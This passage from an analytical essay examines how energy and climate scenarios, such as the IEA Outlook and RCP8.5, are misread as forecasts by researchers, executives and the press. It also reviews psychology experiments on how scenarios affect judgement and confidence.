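
New policies probably explain a real part of the errors in the solar projections, and cheaper panels and the model itself explain much of the rest. None of these comparisons shows how much each contributed.

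### The Hormuz crisis as a test

The crisis in the Strait of Hormuz began months after the IEA published the 2025 *Outlook*. By April 2026, oil production in the affected Gulf countries was 14.4 million barrels a day below its prewar level, according to IEA figures in Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA*. More than 4 billion people live in countries that get over 30% of their oil through the strait, according to Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026).

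The crisis upset the IEA's short-term forecasts at once. In May the agency expected oil demand of 104 million barrels a day in 2026, 1.3 million less than it had forecast before the war. By August it had cut its figure to 103.29 million, according to Argus Media's *IEA sees greater oil demand fall in 2026* (2026). That was about 2% below the pre-war forecast. The IEA had stated no condition that would excuse the error, but few people would call the agency careless for leaving out a war.

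It is much harder to say what the crisis means for the long-term scenarios, and nobody seems to have published a proper comparison of the 2025 set with the events of 2026. Journalists have instead compared one edition with the next. The main scenarios barely changed, and Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, found only incremental reductions in fossil fuel demand in four of the IEA's five futures. This could mean that even a very large shock matters little by 2050, in which case the 2025 scenarios are still about as good as they were. It could also mean that the IEA's method is slow to pick up the consequences. Comparing the two editions can't show which explanation is right, because both consist of projections.

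The closest parallel to this shock in the COVID-19 evaluation is an unforeseen variant. Applying the Hub's rules here, evaluators would discard everything after the shock, leaving a few months of a 25-year projection. That is reasonable if the aim is to judge the model, but it would not help a finance ministry that had used the scenarios to plan its fuel imports.

The shock was also less surprising than Omicron. In its 2024 *Outlook*, the IEA warned that conflict in the Middle East created a high risk of disruption to oil and gas supplies, and noted that around 20% of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passed through the Strait of Hormuz. Yet the agency added its Low Hormuz Case only in 2026, when the crisis was already under way.

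After Omicron, the COVID-19 modellers began to include hypothetical variants that could escape existing immunity, without knowing which variant would come next. Howerton and colleagues judged these later scenarios valid for the whole period they could check. An energy agency could likewise include a large supply disruption in every edition without trying to predict where it would happen.

The crisis will complicate later tests of the 2025 scenarios. Xinhua reports that 25 countries have announced new electrification policies since February 2026, and that imports of solar panels and batteries have risen quickly in Africa and Asia. If oil demand in 2035 turns out lower than in the 2025 scenarios, the IEA will be able to cite these responses to explain the gap. The Additional Response Case, which Evans says shows a steeper decline in oil and gas, could help limit how much of the gap can be explained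 this way, because it estimates in advance how much some of these responses might matter.

### Why energy studies rarely separate the two errors

The COVID-19 evaluation was possible because the Hub repeated much the same exercise 14 times in under two years for most of the country's states and published its assumptions in advance, and because health agencies measured many of the real conditions. With that many cases, researchers can test whether projections do better on average when their assumptions hold, but they can't determine what would have happened in a particular round if the unforeseen variant had never appeared.

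Energy researchers have far fewer outcomes to work with, and they lack the simple ratio that climate researchers use. They could learn a good deal by rerunning an old model with the actual policies and costs, but outsiders seldom have what they need to do this.

In *More Renewable Energy Leads to a Faster Transition at Lower Cost*, Aghahosseini, Solomon and colleagues (2026) reproduced two of the IEA's scenarios in a different model. They report that limited access to detailed data, assumptions, constraints and processes made this difficult. The IEA's material lacked hourly profiles of demand, wind and sunshine, so they had to supply their own. They left out the net-zero scenario because it had no regional data.

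They also took the amounts of solar and other capacity directly from the IEA's results. This let them compare the scenarios' costs, but it bypassed the part of the IEA's model that critics distrust, which calculates how much solar the world builds. Pielke asks whether policy, technology, economics or flawed scenarios explain the gaps in solar and nuclear power. The IEA could begin to answer this for the 2012 solar figure by rerunning that year's model with the subsidies governments actually paid, and then again with the actual price of panels.

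## How executives, researchers and the press read published scenarios

Critics say that readers take scenarios for forecasts, but few researchers have checked by asking them. Rerunning an old model would not test this claim, because it would show what the developers got wrong rather than how readers understood the numbers. The most detailed evidence comes from Switzerland, where one set of scenarios has unusual political influence. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, the Swiss government decided to phase out nuclear power and based its new energy strategy on a scenario from *Energy Perspectives*, a 900-page study it had commissioned from a consulting company.

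### Sailors and divers

For *Understanding the Role of Scenarios in Swiss Energy Research*, Braunreiter, Wemyss and colleagues (2016) held 13 interviews with 19 people from energy research groups. They compare a scenario study to an iceberg, with the main results above the water and the model, data and assumptions below it. Researchers they call sailors cite the main results as a picture of a plausible future, often to show that their own field will matter. Those they call divers take particular figures from below the surface, such as population or the efficiency of a solar panel, and use them in their own calculations. Braunreiter (2020), in *Contested Futures*, includes a later version of the study with 16 researchers, of whom nine were divers and six were sailors.

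Divers are unlikely to mistake a whole scenario for a forecast, because they mostly ignore the future it describes. One told the interviewers, "I don't really look at the results". But a diver who copies a population figure from a scenario may still be treating that number as a forecast.

Sailors come closer to the critics' description. One researcher in this group used scenarios as a loose kind of forecast, thinking that reality would probably differ from the scenario but that its general direction was still a useful guide. Another wanted to know "which interval is the most likely", and a third was astonished that energy demand up to 2050 appeared as "just a thin black line" with no range around it. Braunreiter treats the request for a likeliest interval as a misunderstanding, because most energy scenarios claim no probability. The request could equally mean that the researcher had noticed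 the omission and minded it. The third researcher would also have had little reason to complain about the black line if they had taken it for a reliable forecast.

Of the 16 researchers, 14 had used *Energy Perspectives* in their work, and ten of those had used no other study. They always used the same one of its three scenarios, the one behind the government's strategy. In the earlier interviews, some people didn't know that such studies usually contain several scenarios. Many of these researchers weren't looking at a range at all, whereas critics worry that readers treat the lowest and highest values in a set of scenarios as the limits of what can happen.

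But they didn't necessarily expect the official scenario to come true. One said that people "usually don't ask any further questions" about government data. Another admired the modelling in a study published by Greenpeace but wouldn't cite it because it "would just not look serious". Researchers who choose a scenario to satisfy reviewers may have no view about how likely it is, but their readers can't see this. Braunreiter warns that repeated use of a few scenarios could create an impression of certainty.

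The scenario developers among the interviewees did not have this difficulty, and several stressed that their results were not forecasts. Any misunderstanding was between specialists in the same small research community. The sample was small and deliberately varied, so it cannot show how common the misunderstanding was, and Braunreiter relied on what people said they did. The dominance of one official study may also be specific to Switzerland.

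### Executives who want to know how likely a scenario is

For *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status-quo?* (2023), Braunreiter, Marchand and Blumer interviewed 22 people who make investment decisions at 20 Swiss electricity utilities, from small municipal companies to international ones. They held the interviews in spring 2019 and found many of the interviewees through an industry association's list of people interested in scenarios, so the group was probably better informed than most executives.

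On average, each interviewee knew of nine scenario studies, but 13 of the 22 had used no more than three. With so few, the choice of studies matters a great deal, though it doesn't prove that these people had a narrow view of the future, since three studies can easily contain a dozen scenarios. Most interviewees did not search for new studies and relied on publishers they already knew. The IEA's *Outlook* was the most popular international series, followed by the scenarios of Shell and BP.

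Nine of the 22 thought a scenario needed to indicate how likely it was. Others objected that probabilities would defeat the purpose of asking "what if". One executive was willing to supply the probability personally and told the interviewers, "It is my job as the reader and interpreter". Schneider expected readers to do this when he argued with the IPCC's scenario authors in 2001, and Gould meant the same thing by delegating the choice to the reader.

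Delegation works only if readers can judge the assumptions, and few of these executives had the time or interest to study them. Half thought that people had to help develop a scenario to understand how its results came about. Most instead judged a scenario's credibility by its results, and an important test was whether those results matched what they already expected.

These readers had almost the opposite problem to the one critics describe. They had a forecast of their own before they opened the report, and they trusted the scenario that agreed with it. Wack, by contrast, wanted scenarios to disturb managers' expectations. Only one interviewee described using extreme scenarios to test the company's strategy. Interviewees more often used scenarios to get data for their company's own models or to keep up with the industry.

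Most of the executives also thought scenarios were biased towards their publishers' views. "Of course, I know that Shell scenarios are biased," said one, who accepted this because the source of the bias was clear. Such a reader doesn't naively treat Shell's scenarios as forecasts. But to correct for the bias, the reader needs some idea of where an unbiased scenario would lie, which seems to require a view of what is likely.

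The interviewers also asked the executives whether they agreed with six statements, on topics including the difference between forecasts and projections. The answers would have been the most direct test of the critics' claim, but Braunreiter and colleagues don't report how many executives agreed or disagreed. The nearest figure is the nine who wanted likelihoods, but they may have wanted a forecast without believing they had been given one.

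### "IEA predicts"

Newspapers offer many more examples than the interviews do, but it is harder to tell what the writers believed. On 12 November 2025, the IEA published the *Outlook* with the revived Current Policies Scenario, in which oil demand grows until 2050. The Reuters story *World Oil and Gas Demand Could Grow Until 2050, IEA Says* (Twidale, 2025) used the cautious "could" in both its headline and its opening. It then used "predicted" four times for the IEA's findings before reporting that the agency does not regard its scenarios as forecasts.

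Other outlets dropped the "could" from their headlines. Pakistan Today's *IEA revises outlook, predicts global oil and gas demand growth until 2050* opens by saying that demand could grow. Oman Observer's *Oil & Gas demand to grow until 2050, peak around 2030* (2025) has the same opening sentence. Its headline also contradicts itself, because it combines results from the Current Policies and Stated Policies scenarios without the conditions that make them compatible.

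Keeping a scenario's condition takes only a few words. S&P Global (2025) put "under the current policy climate" in its first sentence. The Financial Times did the same in a story that also ran in The Irish Times as *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025). The story also quoted Birol, who explained that the IEA assigned no probabilities: "We just put the scenarios on the table."

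But the Financial Times arguably attached the wrong condition to the scenario. It described the scenario as what happens if the world continues on its present trajectory, which is the "business as usual" reading that the IEA had warned against. Yearly solar additions had risen tenfold in a decade. In the scenario they level off, which would be a change of trajectory even if no government changed a law.

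In *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?*, published on Sustainability by Numbers, the data researcher Hannah Ritchie collected headlines about the IEA's scenario from several newspapers and concluded that at least half were plainly incorrect, because the IEA had made no prediction. She also found it implausible that electric cars' share of global sales would rise from 25% to 40% by 2035 and then fall slightly, as it does in the scenario.

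She therefore argued both that the scenario is not a forecast and that it would be a poor one. The second point is not strictly an objection to a "what if", but it was probably what her readers most wanted to know. Similarly, RMI reminded readers that no IEA scenario is a forecast, then checked the 2019 scenarios against events. It found that solar, wind and electric cars had grown up to two or three times as fast as that year's Current Policies Scenario had projected.

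Evans also objected to calling the Current Policies Scenario "business as usual". Yet the article's headline said that fossil fuel use "will peak before 2030" unless governments abandon their stated policies. This wording is conditional, but it presents the Stated Policies Scenario as the normal course of events. Even writers who understand that scenarios are not predictions find it hard to report them without suggesting which one to expect.

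Campaigners on both sides argued as if the IEA had issued a forecast. The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group, wrote that the agency "expects" oil demand of 113 million barrels a day in 2050, and was pleased that this was closer to other forecasts. Eco-Business' *More fossil fuels by 2050?* quoted Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who objected that the scenario was "not representative of reality", and itself described the IEA as forecasting growth under business as usual. Both campaigners' reactions would make little sense if the scenario were only a thought experiment.

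Still, these headlines are examples that critics and commentators noticed, not a representative sample. An editor may write "predicts" because it is short, and readers may know that such figures are uncertain. The coverage shows that press reports often omit a scenario's conditions, but it doesn't show that anyone made a decision as though those conditions didn't exist. Press reports don't always omit them, either. A year later, Beer presented the 2026 *Outlook* as five "possible" futures.

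### How RCP8.5 became the expected future

There is better evidence about the emissions pathway RCP8.5, because scientists who defend its use admit that people misread it. It is named for its forcing in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt writes in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that work on the pathways began in 2007, when the IPCC wanted new ones that spanned the published literature. The developers were short of time, so they gave climate modellers the greenhouse gas concentrations first. The matching accounts of population, economies and policy were ready for use only about a decade later.

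RCP8.5 was the highest of the four pathways. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster place it at around the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios then available, which assumed no additional climate policy. RCP8.5 assumed that coal use would grow fivefold by 2100 and carbon dioxide emissions would triple. Global emissions had just risen by 30% in a decade, so continued growth in fossil fuels did not seem far-fetched.

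The 90th percentile describes RCP8.5's rank among published scenarios, though it is easy to mistake for a probability. If modellers had published nine baselines below it and one above, and another team then added ten variants with very high coal use, RCP8.5 would fall to about the middle of the list without any change in the world's prospects. The percentile does show that the developers knew they were choosing an extreme case.

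When Keywan Riahi and colleagues introduced RCP8.5 in 2011, they presented it as a high-emissions pathway but also called it "a relatively conservative business as usual case". By "conservative" they presumably meant that they assumed slow income growth and modest improvements in technology. A reader who saw only the phrase could easily take RCP8.5 for a cautious estimate of where the world was heading.

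Many readers have treated scenarios as predictions. Schmidt writes that banks and consultants have used climate projections "as if they were real predictions", and that people who plan for climate change have often assumed particular pathways to be the most likely. Hausfather and colleagues blame poor communication between the energy modellers who develop scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. So the misreading began among scientists, who could read and understand the original papers. This is the strongest support for the critics' claim, and it comes from people who do not want to discredit climate research.

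Using RCP8.5 was sometimes justified, though. Researchers who want to know what happens at 4°C of warming need model runs that get that hot, and how the runs get there matters little. High emissions also make weak effects easier to detect. Schmidt gives the example of Greenland, where no ice sheet model in one large comparison simulated melting as fast as observed, even with RCP8.5 forcing. When ice models respond too weakly, exaggerated forcing may produce more realistic melting.

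Pielke, one of the most persistent critics of RCP8.5, also accepts exploratory uses of extreme scenarios. The disagreement is mostly about treating the results as forecasts. A study may correctly find that a city floods every year under RCP8.5, but telling the city to expect yearly floods requires a separate argument.

### An argument over emissions so far

In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. Hausfather and Peters brought the criticism to a wider audience in *Nature* in January 2020, asking scientists to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They wrote that the scenario had been meant "to explore an unlikely high-risk future". GB News later quoted that passage in *Climate scientists admit doomsday scenario no longer believable*.

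Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 that August in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They reported that its cumulative carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the real total, and argued that it was the best match up to the middle of the century under current and stated policies. Anyone who defends a scenario by its match with events has to count a mismatch against it, and can't then say that it was never supposed to match them.

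The match was also rather weak evidence about 2100. Suppose emissions start at 40 billion tonnes a year, then stay there in one scenario and grow by 1% a year in another. After 15 years, total emissions are 600 billion tonnes in the first and about 650 billion in the second, a difference of only 8%. After 95 years, yearly emissions in the growing scenario are 2.6 times as high. Quite different scenarios can therefore look much alike over the first 15 years, particularly when estimates of past emissions are uncertain.

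Hausfather and Peters replied that the match was close only because emissions from land use, such as clearing forests, were higher than in RCP8.5 and made up for lower emissions from fossil fuels. If so, errors had again cancelled out, and the match would not support the enormous growth in coal use that critics doubted.

### Dropping the scenario in 2026

In April 2026, a large group of researchers led by Detlef van Vuuren published *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, which describes a new set of scenarios for the IPCC's next assessment. The set includes high scenarios for exploring severe risks, medium ones tied to current policy, and low ones. The group judged that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends in emissions.

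The change lowered the highest scenario's warming in 2100 from 4.6 to 3.3°C, according to bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026). The lower end of the range also moved, because emissions had not fallen fast enough for any pathway to stay below 1.5°C throughout. In E&E News' *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*, van Vuuren said that warming in the best pathway his group could think of peaks at about 1.7 or 1.8°C and then falls.

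Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* reports that President Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE" on social media on 17 May, adding that a United Nations committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" CEI, an American advocacy group, argued in *RCP8.5* that the scenario had misinformed costly regulations. Andrew King, one of the researchers who designed the new set of scenarios, interpreted the news more positively in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (2026), crediting action on climate change.

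Schmidt denied that the replacement was an admission and called it a normal update. He is right that an update was due anyway. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* points out that researchers finished the previous scenarios between 2015 and 2017 with data up to 2015, so several projected years were already over when the IPCC used the scenarios in 2021. After that long, even an accurate scenario needs a new starting point.

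But a new starting point doesn't explain why the group removed the top of the range. The reasons Van Vuuren and colleagues gave for that all concern what has happened in the world, and the lowest pathway was lost for the same kind of reason. Developers therefore do consider outcomes when they decide which futures belong in a set, even if they say they aren't making predictions.

This is a smaller concession than Trump thought. Suppose the consultant in the earlier example had included a future with 12,000 electric cars in 2035, and by 2034 the town had only 3,000. Dropping that future in 2034 would be sensible, but it wouldn't show that the consultant had been wrong to include it years before. Likewise, "have become implausible" is a judgement about 2026. Whether RCP8.5 was a mistake in 2011 depends on what people could have known then.

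Pielke also argues, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment under Schmidt's post, that a scenario requiring five times the proven reserves of coal "is not plausible by any standard". Hausfather and colleagues partly agree. They write that a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible, but they still think a doubling was possible.

The argument about reserves would also apply to the scenario that replaced RCP8.5. In his reply to the same reader, Pielke cites the new paper's acknowledgment that fossil fuel use in the new high scenario is considerably larger than estimated reserves. Reserves include only known deposits that companies can extract at current prices with current technology, so it is physically possible to use more than that. But since the new scenario exceeds reserves, the group must have dropped RCP8.5 for different reasons from those Pielke considers decisive.

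People who want to celebrate climate policy can also misread RCP8.5, by treating it as where the world had been heading. The new medium scenario leads to about 2.8°C of warming in 2100, some 1.7°C less than RCP8.5, and on that reading policy and technology have prevented the whole difference. Hausfather and colleagues instead compare the medium scenario with the average of the old baselines, about 3.5°C, and estimate progress of around 0.7°C. They stress that nobody can know the true baseline. Howerton and Lessler's equation has the same unknown, the outcome under conditions that never came about.

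A judgement that a scenario is implausible may not last. Evans recalls that when the IEA dropped its Current Policies Scenario in 2020, it found it "difficult to imagine" such a path prevailing. Five years later, it brought the scenario back. The new high climate scenario assumes that governments undo recent policies and clean technology improves more slowly. Its central estimate is 3.3°C of warming in 2100, but the range is 2.5 to 4.4°C once uncertainty about the climate's response is included, so dropping RCP8.5 has not ruled out 4°C of warming.

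### Who is responsible for a misreading?

Developers usually blame the people who misuse their scenarios. The IEA can fairly do so, at least for the headlines of 2025. It explained on 6 November, six days before publishing the *Outlook*, that its scenarios were not predictions, and it repeated the warning in the report. An editor who wrote "predicts" in the headline of a story whose first sentence said "could" can't reasonably blame the agency.

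Critics can answer that the IEA knew this would happen, because reporters had been presenting its scenarios as expectations since at least 2012. A publisher should do more than deny responsibility for such a predictable misreading, especially if it is easy to prevent. The IEA could state the condition next to any number it expects people to quote. It could also choose a more informative name, since "Current Policies" sounds like the world's present course. "No New Policies" would be clearer, although it would still leave out the pessimistic assumptions about technology.

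Braunreiter recommends that publishers explain how to use their scenarios and point out typical mistakes. That would probably help the Swiss researchers who didn't know that a study contained several scenarios. The IEA's experience suggests that a separate explanation isn't enough, because the readers who most need it are unlikely to look for it.

The developers of RCP8.5 bear more of the blame. They used the phrase "business as usual", and climate modellers received the concentrations years before the full explanation of how society might produce them. Thomas Fuller, commenting under Schmidt's post, complained that corrections had not come in time, while researchers were publishing paper after paper with RCP8.5 as the base case. *Nature* published Hausfather and Peters's article nine years after the scenario was introduced.

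Slow revision made this worse. Schmidt thinks that a decade between sets is far too long and that annual updates would be possible if funders made them a priority, so funders are partly responsible. But annual revision alone wouldn't prevent misreading, since the IEA already revises its scenarios every year and reporters still present them as predictions.

Users of scenarios have duties too, and these grow with the stakes. A bank that uses a climate pathway to value its loans can pay someone to study the model's assumptions, which a newspaper reader can't be expected to do. The bank should also ask why it chose that pathway over the others, because a better disclaimer would make little difference if it never asks.

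None of this makes a scenario a forecast in hindsight, but a publisher can be at fault for encouraging people to expect a particular future, even if its conditional claim about that future was sound. The 2026 climate scenarios may soon provide another example. Their designers named them for their emissions, including a "medium" scenario tied to current policy. That name is simpler than SSP2-4.5, the label of a middle pathway in the old set, but many readers will probably take "medium" to mean "most likely".

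## What experiments show about scenarios and judgement

Readers can know that a "medium" scenario isn't a forecast and still be influenced by it. Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, argued in the journal *Climatic Change* in 2008 that a few detailed scenarios make people too sure about the future and less likely to consider other possibilities. If they and other critics are right, scenarios do the opposite of what Wack wanted.

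Morgan and Keith argue that every detail added to a storyline makes it seem more probable to most people. The details also make it harder to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. They conclude that scenarios tend to make people overconfident, which leads them to underestimate how widely the future could vary.

In the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, oil demand keeps growing partly because a shortage of public chargers holds back electric cars. A reader who finds this story convincing may think high demand more likely than it is. Another reader may doubt the part about chargers and dismiss high demand, although a boom in air travel could also cause it.

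Psychologists have tested how added detail affects judgements of probability, and whether people notice missing possibilities. The conclusion about published scenarios is an inference from such experiments, and Morgan introduces it in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections* with the words "in my view".

### Detailed stories seem more likely

The main evidence about detail comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who published a long series of experiments in 1983. For one experiment, they questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would also happen that year.

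The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together (both are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers). But any future with both events includes a suspension, so the longer description can't be more probable. The analysts made the same mistake about a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which they thought more likely when the description included a sharp rise in oil prices.

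This result has a more charitable explanation. Each analyst saw only one description, so nobody contradicted themselves. Some may not have thought of an invasion until they read about it, and it is reasonable to raise an estimate after learning of a new way for something to happen. If so, the description helped them as a good scenario should, by showing them a possibility they had missed.

That can't explain the results when the same people judged both descriptions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second group of men is part of the first, but 65% of the students gave it the higher percentage.

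However, only 25% of students made the mistake when the question was reworded to ask how many of 100 men belonged to each group. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities, an argument Collins discusses in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Scenario developers could try this by asking readers to imagine 100 possible futures and say how many would resemble each scenario.

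The experiments support Morgan and Keith's claim about detail, but they don't show how large the effect is for energy scenarios. The analysts more than tripled their estimate for the suspension of relations, but the higher estimate was still below 0.5%. Someone who makes the same relative error about a very unlikely scenario will still think it very unlikely.

Some advocates of scenarios consider it an advantage that scenarios are persuasive. Morgan quotes a chapter by Larry Gregory in a 2001 handbook on forecasting, which recommends scenarios as a way "to enhance a person's or group's expectancies that an event will occur". Gregory adds that this can help a forecast gain acceptance. Consultants who use scenarios this way have little reason to object when clients take them for predictions.

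### Missing possibilities are easy to overlook

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. They gave people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with branches for causes such as the battery and the fuel system and a final branch for all other problems. People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Those with the full diagram put about 8% under "other".

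Another group received the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had attributed 39% of failures to those three causes, so the second group should have put about 47% under "other". They put 14% there and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Professional mechanics also gave too little weight to the missing causes.

A scenario set resembles the shortened diagram, and it usually has no branch for "other". Its readers may therefore divide nearly all the probability among the futures they are shown. The diagram result is the most direct experimental support for the worry that people mistake a published range of futures for the full range of what can happen.

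Part of the result may reflect sensible trust, though. When an expert draws a diagram of car faults, people naturally assume it includes the main ones. Readers of an IEA report may likewise assume that the agency has covered the most important possibilities. If it hasn't, the agency deserves much of the blame.

Morgan recommends starting with the quantity of interest instead of a story. For oil demand in 2050, analysts would list every development that might make it very high and every one that might make it very low, then have others criticise and extend the lists. This should uncover more routes to each outcome than a single narrative can contain. Some of the problem would remain, because people can also fail to notice what is missing from a list.

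### The pull of a number

People's estimates also tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, they spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of each participant, having rigged it to stop at 10 or 65. The participant said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for people who saw 65.

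Nobody could have mistaken the wheel's apparently random number for a forecast, yet it could shift an estimate by 20 percentage points. A disclaimer may therefore do little to stop IEA figures from influencing readers' estimates, since readers have good reasons to take those figures seriously.

But the experimenters made people compare the answer with the number, and most participants presumably knew little about the subject. An analyst who follows the oil market has other information to rely on. A scenario set also contains several numbers, which may pull estimates in different directions, so it wouldn't obviously narrow the range.

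Scenarios also can't be blamed for all the overconfidence that their readers show. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013) summarises laboratory studies in which people estimated facts such as the length of the Panama Canal, without any scenarios. They gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time but missed it between 5% and 50% of the time. To find out whether scenarios make overconfidence worse, researchers have to compare people who receive them with people who don't.

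### Forecasting sales with and without scenarios

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, made this comparison with 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey. The students saw graphs of 20 weeks of demand for six phones and tablets. For each product, they forecast the next week's demand, stated how confident they were that the real figure would be within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many units to produce.

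One group received only the graphs. Two other groups also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other. For one phone, the optimistic scenario described good reviews and a favourable economy, and the pessimistic one described a dispute with a supplier.

The experimenters had generated the figures by adding random variation to a constant demand of 125 units, so the best possible forecast was always 125. Students without scenarios were wrong by 16.9 units on average, compared with 24.3 for those given the mild scenarios and 23.4 for those given the strong ones. The groups with scenarios also made worse production decisions.

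The reason seems to be that students paid attention to only one scenario in each pair. If demand had just risen above average, they followed the optimistic scenario and discounted the pessimistic one, and they did the reverse after a fall. In the less variable series, when the latest week's demand was 20 units above average, students without scenarios were estimated to forecast about 21 units more than after an average week, and students with scenarios about 30 units more. The scenarios apparently gave students a reason to expect a random rise to continue.

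The scenarios didn't make the students more overconfident, contrary to what Morgan and Keith's argument would suggest. All three groups were extremely overconfident. Their answers implied that demand had a standard deviation of about 5 or 6 units, when the true figure was 12.5 for half of the products and 25 for the others. The overconfidence may have had little room to increase, but the scenarios didn't correct it either.

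The experiment was a rather hard test of scenarios, because the stories had no connection with the demand figures. A student who expected lower sales after reading about a supplier dispute was sensible, but the adjustment was scored as an error. Real scenarios usually contain some relevant information, which might make up for the harm.

The students themselves found the scenarios useful for making forecasts, rating them 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the mild group and 4.3 in the strong group. Readers' satisfaction with a scenario is therefore poor evidence that it has improved their judgement.

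### Do scenarios make people more confident?

Other experiments have produced conflicting results about confidence. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, tested the common belief that several scenarios keep people from trusting one forecast too much. Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013), in *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, gave people scenarios together with past data and a model's forecasts, much as a company's planning department might. Schnaars and Topol studied scenarios in sales forecasting in 1987. The best-known evidence in favour of scenarios is Paul Schoemaker's, published in 1993.

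Most of these experiments used students. By contrast, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports on workshops for company executives, government planners and others who knew the American freight system.

| Experiment | Participants | Scenarios | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnaars and Topol, 1987 | People making sales forecasts | Read an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle one | More confident, no more accurate |
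| Schoemaker, 1993 | MBA students | Did a scenario exercise on business issues they chose | Gave wider ranges than before |
| Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996 | Psychology students | Read one or several | More confident than people without scenarios |
| Önkal and colleagues, 2013 | People working alone and in groups | Read a best case, a worst case or both | More confident in their ranges |
| Phadnis and colleagues, 2014 | Freight transport experts | Discussed one, then saw three or four | Average confidence unchanged |
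| Goodwin and colleagues, 2019 | Business students | Read an optimistic and a pessimistic one | Overconfidence unchanged, forecasts less accurate |

The experiments measured different kinds of confidence, so their results should not be tallied against each other. Schoemaker's students gave ranges for quantities such as profit margins, and a wider range meant they were less sure of the outcome. The freight experts said how confident they were that an agency should make a particular investment. Someone who believes a rail line will be useful in every scenario can be very confident about building it without knowing which future will come about.

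Schoemaker also had no comparison group without scenarios. Asking people for the same range twice may suggest to them that their first answer was too narrow, so the scenario exercise may not account for all of the change. Kuhn and Sniezek's result is more reliable in this respect because they had a comparison group.

Familiarity with the subject is another possible explanation. Schoemaker's students worked on issues they had chosen, while Kuhn and Sniezek asked theirs about topics such as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population. A scenario may remind people who know a subject of complications they had neglected, but make people who know little about it feel better informed by giving them a story where they had none.

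### One scenario, several or opposite ones

The number of scenarios matters, but adding more doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence. In Schnaars and Topol's experiment, confidence rose even though people read three scenarios. In Kuhn and Sniezek's, it rose whether people read one or several.

The freight workshops show most clearly how a single scenario can influence people. Before each workshop, the experts judged whether an agency should make particular investments over the next 30 years. The organisers then assigned each expert one scenario at random. The experts read it, discussed it in a group and judged the investments again. In the afternoon they saw all the scenarios and made their judgements a third time.

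In the workshop at an American port, the experts tended to move towards investments that suited their own scenario. After the morning session, 71% of their judgements had changed. Across all investments, 47% of the changed judgements became more favourable and 53% less favourable. For investments that had looked useful in the scenario, 63% became more favourable, and for those that had looked wasteful, 69% became less favourable.

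The experts were asked what the agency should actually do, so they apparently treated a hypothetical scenario as evidence about the real future. However, they had helped decide which investments were useful in their scenario, and some may just have wanted to be consistent. They were also less likely to change judgements they had been certain about beforehand, and changed only 37% of them.

The experts' average confidence barely changed, from 0.811 before they saw any scenarios to 0.814 at the end of the day, after they had seen them all. About 70% of individual judgements had changed, but increases and decreases in confidence cancelled out. These results suggest that it is risky to consult only one scenario from a set, as most of the Swiss researchers did.

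Seeing opposite scenarios can also distort forecasts. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, a study of best and worst cases, people made forecasts based on one scenario. Those who had also seen an opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts in the direction of the original one and were more confident in them. A forecast of sales in a boom shouldn't depend on whether the forecaster has also read about a recession. If the effect extends to energy scenarios, publishing the Current Policies and Stated Policies scenarios side by side could make them seem more different than they are.

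Building scenarios may work better than reading them. Goodwin and colleagues cite research in which people who made up their own scenarios found them more plausible and became less overconfident. But the same research found that people predicting when they would finish a task focused on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones. Goodwin and colleagues suggest giving the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios to separate groups, so that neither gets ignored.

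### Does it help to say "this is not a forecast"?

The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's note says, without giving data, that many users "promptly drop or ignore the cautionary language", and names the IEA's products as a particular example. The note also acknowledges that nobody yet understood well whether and how readers use the high and low figures some organisations publish.

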